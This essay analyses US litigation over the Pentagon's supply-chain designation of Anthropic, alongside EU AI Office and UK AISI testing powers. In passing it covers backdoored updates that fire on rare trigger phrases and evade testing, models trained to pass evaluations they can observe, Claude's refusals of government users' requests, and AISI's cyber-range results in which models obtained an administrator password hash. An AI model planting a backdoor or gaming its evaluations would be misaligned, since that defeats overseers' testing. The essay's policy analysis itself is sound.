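Lin found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could switch off a model running on the department's systems. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, explained in a written declaration that once the company hands a model to the department or a main contractor, the model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't reach it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. To alter anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the department decides whether to install it. The government offered no evidence against this.

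Michael's account changed during the lawsuit. In a declaration of 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update, and they told the court that live access to deployed models wasn't the department's real concern. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

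The "approval role" also turned out to be smaller than it first appeared. Michael traced it to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic had said that the department would have to call for permission if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic was offering to consider exceptions, but the memorandum made this sound like a demand to vet operations.

Michael may have written in a hurry and corrected himself after learning from Anthropic's court filings how the software works. If so, his assessment was wrong about the most alarming risk when Hegseth relied on it. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the department had shown the company its reasons first, which is partly why she found a breach of due process. She also took the changing explanations as evidence that officials had put together their reasons after deciding.

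### A negotiator writes the risk assessment

The department's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation under section 3252. Michael made the assessment instead, while he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said in a declaration that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for supply-chain assessments of AI, and that it had the expertise. Lin responded that nobody had amended the regulation, and that Michael hadn't claimed the intelligence under secretary was unavailable. She held that the designation broke the department's rules and rejected the argument that the error was harmless.

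The breach was that the wrong office wrote the assessment, so Lin didn't need to find that Michael was biased, which is usually hard to prove. This particular rule depended on who wrote it, whatever its quality, so even a rushed memorandum by the intelligence under secretary would have satisfied the rule. Still, the rule is useful because an assessor in another office has no contract to win, and a company can enforce a written rule about who does the work more easily than a general expectation of fairness.

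Michael's double role as risk assessor and negotiator also hurt the government. On 4 March, a day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email wasn't in the administrative record, but Lin admitted it under an exception for evidence that an agency acted in bad faith, and found it inconsistent with Michael's description of Anthropic two days earlier as a hostile company. Negotiators do say encouraging things to close a deal, and the department might reasonably have wanted a contract that reduced a risk it took seriously. But because Michael held both roles, what he wrote as a negotiator became evidence about his risk assessment.

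By the end of March, Michael had also become the department's witness. A testing body would run into similar trouble if the same staff helped negotiate a developer's contract, assessed the developer's model, and then defended the assessment in court. The developer's lawyers could use emails from each job to attack the staff's work in the others.

### Testing before use

According to Ramasamy, the department and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. They run security tests and give the model prompts that imitate the work it will do. They then compare its answers with those of baseline models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise the testing, but it responds to feedback.

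Lin used that testing to answer the government's fallback argument. If Anthropic slipped something harmful into an update, she reasoned, the department would have a chance to find it before installing the update. The government had produced no evidence that the tests would fail, so there was no emergency to justify skipping a hearing. The department had also audited its existing Anthropic software for intrusions and didn't claim to have found any.

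Arbitrary-and-capricious review is normally limited to the administrative record, which didn't include Ramasamy's declaration. For that claim, Lin admitted it under exceptions, as background on how the technology works, which the record didn't cover, and as evidence that the government's stated reasons were a pretext. She noted that she would have reached the same conclusion without it. The government was in a weak position to object, because its own lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing and had added Michael's two declarations to the record after the decision. The constitutional claims were simpler, because courts can consider evidence from outside the record on those.

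Lin's evidence about the department's testing was a description by an employee of Anthropic, whose product the department was testing. Lin gave it so much weight because nobody disputed it. No tester gave evidence, and the order cites no test results.

The department could have disputed it. One of its own evaluators might have explained that ordinary testing usually misses a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase, because the testers would have to guess the phrase. That is a fair point about AI models in general, and it would at least have given Lin a disagreement between experts on the due-process claim instead of one side's unanswered account. But it wouldn't have explained why Anthropic was more likely than other suppliers to plant a backdoor, and the government had no good answer to that.

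On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the designation exceeded section 3252 and was arbitrary, and that the government had punished the company for its speech without a fair hearing.

### The D.C. Circuit's view of the same events

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Like Lin, the majority drew largely on Michael's memorandum to describe the department's reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

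In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas gave three grounds for finding "ample support". First, Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude. Second, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Third, a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would perform. According to press reports that Anthropic put in the record, the operation was the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

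By this stage the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The majority didn't need it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Katsas even called the manipulation a "certainty" because Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks.

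The two courts therefore read several of the same facts very differently:

| Evidence | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that Anthropic could alter or shut off a deployed model | Unfounded, and the government offered nothing to support it | Abandoned by the government and unnecessary to the result |
| Claude's refusals of requests from government users | A health agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem | Proof that Anthropic's restrictions can block official work |
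| Anthropic's question about a military operation | One executive's remark to a contractor, with no action afterwards | A reason for the department to doubt that Claude would perform |
| Finding that no less intrusive measure would do | Boilerplate, with no sign that anyone had considered alternatives | Upheld |

The refusals are weaker evidence than the majority's summary suggests. The incident Lin described took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The majority probably relied on the same incident, since Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions refusals of researchers' questions at one agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial product, which has filters that can intervene when they detect a harmful request. The military uses a separate version, Claude Gov. Its only comparable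 safeguard scores prompts for risk and can't intervene, so the CDC incident shows little about what Claude Gov would refuse.

Katsas had a stronger argument about training. Anthropic alone decides what values to train into the next model, and the department can accept or reject the result without seeing everything that went into it. He cited statements by Amodei and by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, about how the company gives Claude a set of principles and a character. Anthropic discusses this more openly than most developers. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that it is safer to describe training in less detail, but testing bodies rely on developers to describe it.

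Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. According to Steptoe's summary, she thought that FASCSA, like section 3252, requires malicious intent. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and could see no evidence of malice.

### Two statutes, and two degrees of deference

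Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's ruling, because the two statutes differ. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. FASCSA's definition covers the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" the product.

This changes what the government has to prove. It would need evidence of bad intentions to show that a company is an adversary, and it had only a quarrel in the press and one executive's question. Showing that a company may manipulate its product instead requires evidence of what the company does, which Anthropic had already described. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's summary that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does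 it".

But the wording alone didn't settle the matter, because Henderson read the same sentence of FASCSA and disagreed. In that sentence, "manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and Anthropic argued that it should take its meaning from them. The majority gave the word its plain meaning. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Steptoe adds that the majority resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because of the national-security concerns. Courts are otherwise supposed to decide for themselves what a statute means, so deference seems to have influenced even how the majority defined "manipulate".

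Besides the terms "adversary" and "any person", the courts also differed in how they reviewed the secretary's finding on less intrusive measures. Both statutes require the secretary to determine in writing that such measures aren't reasonably available. Lin looked for signs that someone had considered them, and pointed out that the department could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to stop buying from Anthropic, as both sides agreed it was free to do. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to the equivalent finding. According to Steptoe, the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable.

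The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it in public. Katsas concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential. Lin's case covered more government actions, including Trump's order to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth's order forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company. The government conceded that Hegseth's order had no basis in any statute.

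The same three D.C. judges had already shown caution in April, when they refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is real, but Lin answered that a customer who distrusts a supplier can find another one, and that officially labelling a supplier a "supply chain risk" requires better evidence than distrust.

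On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if possible with all its judges. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided. Unless the court intervenes, the department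 can keep Claude off its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, whatever happens to Lin's ruling.

### What a neutral tester could have settled

Neither ruling rests on findings from CAISI. Lin's order discusses none, and the three grounds Katsas gave do not include a test result. Lin found only one outside assessment among the papers supporting the designation. It was a contractor's preliminary due-diligence report, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and she saw no evidence in it of the risks the department claimed. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs supported Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supported the department. The writers included theologians, retired officers, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google, but no government testing body.

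A body like CAISI could have measured how often Claude Gov refuses lawful military work. If the model had refused none of 300 realistic tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate on tasks like those would have run from zero to about 1.3%. That result would have been much better evidence about the department's fear than a health agency's trouble with a different version. If the model had refused 30 of the tasks, the department would have had solid evidence for a claim it supported mainly with anecdotes.

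Such a test could also have distinguished Anthropic's contractual limits from the restrictions it trains into Claude, which the dispute conflated. The limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance were contract terms, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. If Claude Gov did the forbidden tasks when asked, the dispute was about permission and had little to do with the model's reliability. If it refused them, the majority's worry that it might fail at a critical moment would have had a basis in the product the military used.

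Testers might also have helped with the original disagreement. Amodei's main argument against autonomous weapons was that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Independent tests of Claude's reliability would have been useful to both negotiators in January. They would have mattered much less in court, since neither judgment depended on whether Anthropic was right about this.

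Testing could not settle some of the questions. Testers can find a backdoor but can't prove that a model has none. They also can't examine a model that Anthropic hasn't trained yet, and by the summer the government claimed to be worried about future models. No experiment could show whether Amodei was a potential saboteur or what Congress meant by "manipulate". Even a refusal rate of zero might not have changed the D.C. majority's mind, because Anthropic would still have controlled the training of the next version.

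Timing would also have been a problem. Michael's memorandum was ready one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and even a quick round of automated tests takes a week or two. CAISI's findings could have entered the administrative record only if they had already existed or the department had waited for them.

CAISI wouldn't have been a neutral witness in California anyway, because its parent, the Commerce Department, was a defendant. Commerce offices had removed Anthropic's products from their systems in early March, and Lin gave judgment against the department on the free-speech and due-process claims. Depending on the results, a CAISI scientist would have been testifying either for or against their own employer. In Washington, Commerce wasn't a party, but CAISI could hardly have filed its own brief, because the Justice Department normally represents federal agencies in court and its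 lawyers were defending Hegseth.

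## The EU AI Office as tester, investigator and party in court

The European Commission can demand a developer's documents, test its model, order changes, fine the company, and then defend the fine in the EU's courts. In the American disputes over Anthropic, the government's testers, the officials who acted against the company and the lawyers who defended those officials mostly worked in different offices.

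The AI Office does the daily work, but it is legally part of the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Supervision, investigation, enforcement and monitoring* reproduces Article 88 of the AI Act, which gives the Commission exclusive power over developers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A developer that went to court would be suing the Commission.

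### From a request for documents to a fine

If the AI Office suspected that a model helps hackers more readily than its developer has claimed, it would probably start by requesting documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* covers the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information officials need to check compliance.

If the documents leave doubts, the AI Office can test the model after consulting the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows tests to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers posed by the most capable models, so the office can test a powerful model without suspecting its developer of wrongdoing. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, as the Future of Life Institute explains.

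The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials can demand the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the same access as the developer's employees. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer for better safeguards if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

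Under Article 93, these measures are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for breaking the Act's other rules on models, giving misleading answers or refusing access. For any fine, it must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The developer can challenge the fine at the General Court in Luxembourg, where the Commission's lawyers would defend tests that its own staff ran or commissioned.

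The implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market even before opening formal proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and sees an urgent risk of serious damage. This resembles what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June, except that EU law requires the Commission to give reasons for its decisions, so a developer would at least know what it had to rebut.

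### Powers since August 2026

The enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers' duties began a year earlier, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before then into compliance.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July, also widened the AI Office's jurisdiction. The Office now has sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the Office's officials inspect these companies' premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Daily penalties for obstructing them can reach 5% of average daily turnover.

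The AI Office can also recover the costs of its investigation from a company that broke the rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That gives it a small financial incentive to find a breach. Fines do not give it this incentive, because they go into the EU's general budget.

So far the AI Office has preferred to talk with developers. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and planned to intensify them after August. It doesn't appear to have announced a formal evaluation or a fine under the new powers. It has published *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), for companies that build products on someone else's model. The closest thing to an AI enforcement case is the investigation the Commission opened in January into Grok, the chatbot inside the social network X. eucrim's *Overview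 of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* lists that investigation under a different law, which governs online platforms.

Developers still have reason to be careful in these dialogues, because the implementing regulation doesn't stop the Commission from using what it learns there in a later case.

### Who tests, and who checks the testers

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. Before appointing one, it must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must also declare their interests. A developer may object to the choice, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that ground only if the developer proves the objection "manifestly and unequivocally".

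These rules mostly concern independence from developers. An expert may also depend on the Commission, which can keep a standing list and choose from it repeatedly. The regulation directs officials to consider previous appointments, but an expert who hopes for another contract still has some reason to find what the investigators expect.

The AI Act also set up a scientific panel. Article 68 requires its members to have relevant expertise and be independent of any developer. They must also publish declarations of interest and take no instructions from anyone. The panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

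The Commission can appoint panel members directly as evaluators. The implementing regulation doesn't exclude those who voted for the alert, so a scientist could run the test that checks their own warning. They would know the risk well, but a negative result would mean admitting they had been wrong.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The AI rules do not provide for an oral hearing or a hearing officer, whereas companies in competition cases can ask for an oral hearing run by a hearing officer from outside the investigating team.

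The developer receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted if they promise to keep it confidential. But neither the developer nor its advisers have a right to see internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. The Commission may still use those documents where it needs them to prove an infringement, so the exception can help the Commission more than the developer.

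This could matter a great deal for tests. In the earlier example of 12 failures in 40 trials, the developer's experts would want to know whether the testers had tried other prompts first or dropped any rounds. If the Commission had made the developer switch off its logging, only the Commission would have a record. The regulation doesn't settle whether notes on abandoned rounds would be part of the file or internal documents. The Commission has good reason to switch off the logs, since a developer that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them. A sealed copy of the logs, kept for the court, would prevent this, and the Commission would not hold the only record.

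The court's review of fines also gives the developer some protection. The judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an authority may both investigate and fine a company, as long as a court can examine the whole case afterwards. The AI Act gives the court unlimited jurisdiction over fines only. If the Commission orders a recall, which could easily cost a developer more than the maximum fine, the court can annul the order but can't substitute its own. EU judges have traditionally deferred somewhat to regulators on complex technical questions, though they do check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent.

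### The case against X

The Commission has already used a very similar procedure against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 5 December 2025 it fined the company €120 million. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* breaks this down into €45 million for selling misleading blue checkmarks, €40 million for obstructing researchers and €35 million for an inadequate archive of advertisements. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released the decision in January, before the Commission had published it.

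The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) lists its sources of evidence: X's answers to requests for information, interviews, requests to others, and "its own testing" of X's website. The Commission has scientists for such work at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), part of its in-house research service. But the account of the procedure attributes the tests only to the Commission, so it doesn't show whether ECAT ran them.

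The tests were fairly simple. In *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, Fabbri (2026) describes how officials requested reports from the advertising archive and found that each took 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even when it was empty, because the user's browser had to check for updates exactly 100 times, at two seconds each. A French research institute had searched the archive for the advertisements shown to a sample of users and found only 58% of them, and the Commission's own research supported this. Fabbri points out that outsiders could, in principle, reproduce most of these results.

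Outsiders could seldom repeat an AI Office evaluation as easily as they can time a download in a browser, because very few people have the weights of an unreleased model. Judges reviewing an AI case would therefore have to rely far more on the Commission's account of what its testers did. They could appoint their own expert, but the General Court rarely does.

The Commission both investigated X and made every important decision in the case. It opened the case in December 2023, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed the fine 17 months later. It consulted a board of national regulators during the case. X complained that the investigation had not been impartial and disputed the value of a survey that the Commission had used as evidence. The Commission rejected both complaints.

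X also disputed its access to the file. The Commission gave it the documents cited in the findings and put about 3,800 others in a data room, where X's outside advisers could read them on four laptops without an internet connection. The room was open nine hours a day for five days, which allowed a little under three minutes per document if all four laptops were in constant use. The Commission replied that the advisers could have asked for more time and hadn't, and that it had redacted only five documents. The first point is a fair answer to the complaint about time, but it doesn't address X's objection that its own staff, who knew its systems best, couldn't see most of the file.

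Three lawsuits against the decision reached the EU's courts on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the eight arguments in one of them, brought by X's parent company, X.AI Holdings. The company complains that the Commission relied on evidence it hadn't disclosed first and denied full access to the file. Its other arguments concern who counts as the provider of X, what the law requires and how the Commission calculated the fine. None of the eight disputes a measurement, so the judges could decide that case without examining the tests.

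X goes further in public, saying that the procedural failures suggest "prosecutorial bias". In *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026), ADF International, a conservative legal group that supports the company, attacks the Commission's combined role as regulator, prosecutor and judge. EU lawmakers chose that arrangement, so X would need to show that it breaches the EU's treaties or its charter of rights, which *Menarini* makes difficult.

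### When a finding reaches a damages suit

A Commission finding could also affect lawsuits to which the Commission isn't a party. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm. Only individuals can claim, so the hospital in the earlier example, whose patient records an intruder locked up, couldn't use the directive, but a patient injured because of the attack could try.

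The directive helps such claimants by requiring courts to presume a defect in certain cases, including when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. If the Commission had fined the developer for failing to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, the patient's lawyers would argue that the fine proved the breach.

The developer could reasonably reply that the AI Act's duties for the most capable models are mostly about how a company assesses and manages risk, so they arguably aren't requirements for the product. It could also reply that those duties are aimed at large-scale risks to the EU, and one patient's injury may be too remote from that purpose. The Act's rules for high-risk systems would fit the presumption more easily because they apply to the product itself, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2027 and August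 2028. Even where the presumption applies, the developer can try to prove that the product was safe, and the patient must connect the defect to the injury.

Even without a proven breach, the AI Office's actions could give the patient's claim some weaker support. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must take into account a recall or other safety intervention by an authority. The directive's preamble adds that an intervention doesn't create a presumption of defectiveness by itself, so a request to restrict the model would be one piece of evidence among others. Commitments would help the patient less, since they let the Commission close a case without finding a breach. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a strong reason to settle with the AI Office early.

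The patient may also want the test results. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses. But the implementing regulation allows companies to use documents from the Commission's file only in the Commission's case and related proceedings under the AI Act. The developer would argue that this prevents it from handing over the documents, and a national court would have to decide which rule prevails. The patient might not know to ask for them. The AI Office has to publish its decisions on AI systems, but Article 101 does not require it to publish fines concerning models.

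### Helping national courts

In competition law, the Commission can also act as a friend of the court. A 2003 regulation lets it send written observations to a national court on its own initiative when consistent application of the EU's rules requires it. With the judge's permission, it can speak at the hearing. In a 2004 notice, it promised to stay neutral, to confine its observations to legal and economic analysis, and not to consult the parties about them. It has read this power broadly, and in 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could submit observations in a Dutch tax case on whether a company could deduct a cartel fine from its taxable profits.

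The EU's 2022 Digital Markets Act lets the Commission submit its views to national courts, but the AI Act has no equivalent provision. If a patient's lawsuit depended on what a developer's safety duties mean, the Commission couldn't rely on the AI Act to step in.

National judges can still ask the Commission for evidence. In *Zwartveld* (1990), a Dutch magistrate investigating fishing quota fraud wanted the Commission's inspection reports and testimony from its inspectors. The Court of Justice held that the Commission had to provide both unless it could show a compelling reason to refuse, such as a threat to its independence. A judge in a damages suit could cite that ruling to request an AI Office tester as a factual witness. The Commission would have to justify a refusal more fully than the Commerce Department's lawyers do, because the department's rules prohibit testimony by default.

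The Commission has sued for damages based on its own findings. After fining four lift manufacturers for a cartel, it claimed compensation in a Belgian court because EU institutions had bought overpriced lifts. The companies objected that it was acting as judge in its own case. In *Otis* (2012), the Court of Justice allowed the claim because the companies could challenge the original decision before the EU's judges and the Commission still had to prove its loss in the Belgian court. The Commission could in theory do the same to an AI developer whose product harmed an EU institution, first fining it and then suing it for damages.

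### One institution or several

Combining the roles makes it harder for decision-makers to ignore the testers, as American officials seem to have ignored CAISI in June. In Europe the people who order a recall are also responsible for the tests, and a court can annul the order if the evidence is poor. The AI Office's evaluators would also have a reason to make their work understandable to lawyers, because their colleagues will have to defend it.

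The evidence on speed is mixed. The X case took almost two years from opening to fine, although the tests were simple. An agency that had to persuade a separate tribunal first might well have taken longer. The emergency powers should be faster, but the lack of an outside check matters most when they are used. EU court cases often take years and model generations now last only months, so a developer could win its appeal long after the model had become obsolete. It could ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime, but it would have to show that the harm was urgent.

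There is also a risk of bias. In formal hearings, American rules on separation of functions keep the staff who argue a case from advising those who decide it. The EU's implementing regulation has no such rule for the AI Office. The same official could discuss safeguards with a developer in a friendly dialogue, test its model a month later, and then help draft the decision to fine the developer. Court review can correct a bad decision, but it does little about a tester who stopped at 40 trials because the result already supported the Office's case.

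The Commission could reduce this risk without a new law. ECAT's scientists work in a different department from the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, and the AI Office could put its testers under separate managers too. It could also register each test plan in advance and give the developer's experts the complete logs afterwards. The Commission would still make the final decision, but a developer or judge could check whether its wish to win had affected the tests.

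## The UK AI Security Institute: testing without the power to decide

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can only test models, whereas the EU's AI Office can also fine their developers. AISI reports its findings to ministers and developers, publishes some of them, and leaves the decisions to others. A developer that disagrees with an AISI report has no ruling to appeal against, so the institute's staff are more likely to appear in court as witnesses than the institute is to appear as a party.

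### Status, money and access

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, started AISI in 2023 as a task force, and it became part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). No Act of Parliament created it, so a later government could reorganise it without a vote. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT, and the House of Lords demanded an explanation (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*).

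AISI survived and is growing. Its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak secured early access from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before anyone had settled what that access meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, the companies refused, and the officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. The companies did agree to keep no logs of AISI's tests on their servers. If a developer later disputed a result, only the testers would have a record, as with AI Office tests run with the developer's logging off.

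Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," and thought this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system. AISI's access to models also depends on the American government. According to reports in September 2026, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI disclosed that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. By October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If AISI's evidence helped a British minister ban an American model, AISI might not get access to the next one.

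Developers often report AISI's findings in their own safety documents. Transformer noted that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found, as Anthropic's does for Mythos and Fable. English civil courts admit hearsay, but the Civil Evidence Act 1995 requires judges to consider whether anyone had a motive to misrepresent matters, and whether the statement was edited or made in collaboration with someone else. A developer's summary of AISI's work could be challenged on all of these grounds. AISI's own report would carry more weight, and a court could probably admit it, since the Court of Appeal has allowed a government accident report as evidence in a damages suit.

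### Proposals to change its powers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October, could give AISI a legal basis. Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October, and accounts of it differ widely. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Much will depend on secondary legislation, which ministers plan to write after consulting industry.

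The government has been reluctant to go further. When members of the Lords proposed a "kill switch" that would let the Secretary of State shut down data centres or AI systems as a last resort, the Cabinet Office replied that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced new protections in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that they created no new regulatory power and placed no duty on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

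Under the kill-switch proposal, a minister would have made the decision, presumably relying on evidence from AISI. The same would be true of a private member's bill, introduced in September, that would ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence by a system's ability to override human authorities in ways that seriously damage national security, so someone would have to test for that ability.

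### Staff with more than one job

AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. That gives AISI's findings a route to the top of government, which CAISI lacked in June. But an opposing lawyer could easily question this dual role. If Leung advised the prime minister to restrict a model and AISI's tests later supported the restriction, the lawyer would ask who on the testing team knew about the advice.

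AISI's role is also widening. It sent Burnham a briefing letter on the growing risks of AI, and he asked it to publish the letter. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that AISI would also publish details of new international standards and that the prime minister was offering developers AISI's expertise for independent evaluations. If a contract or law later required a developer to meet those standards, AISI could give evidence about compliance with rules it had written. It would understand those rules especially well, but it would also have a reason to defend them.

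The government wants investment from the companies whose models AISI tests. In February 2025, on the day it gave AISI its present name, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow (DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Nothing suggests that the agreement changed a test result, but a rival of Anthropic's would bring it up in a dispute.

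Many of AISI's staff came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Because AISI is part of the government, general civil-service rules require staff to declare shareholdings and other interests that their official position could advance, and some need permission for jobs they take after leaving. Staff make these declarations to their employer, whereas members of the EU's scientific panel have to publish theirs. AISI doesn't appear to have published separate rules for people on secondment, or for testers who used to work for a company whose models they now test. It also doesn't appear to have published its testing agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may comment on a draft report or delay it.

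### The Astra report in front of a tribunal

AISI's most striking result so far came on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI designed to be hard to attack. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. The models had to obtain the password hash of an administrator account in the research part of the network. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use it in place of the password itself.

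AISI gave the models that goal and no hints. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

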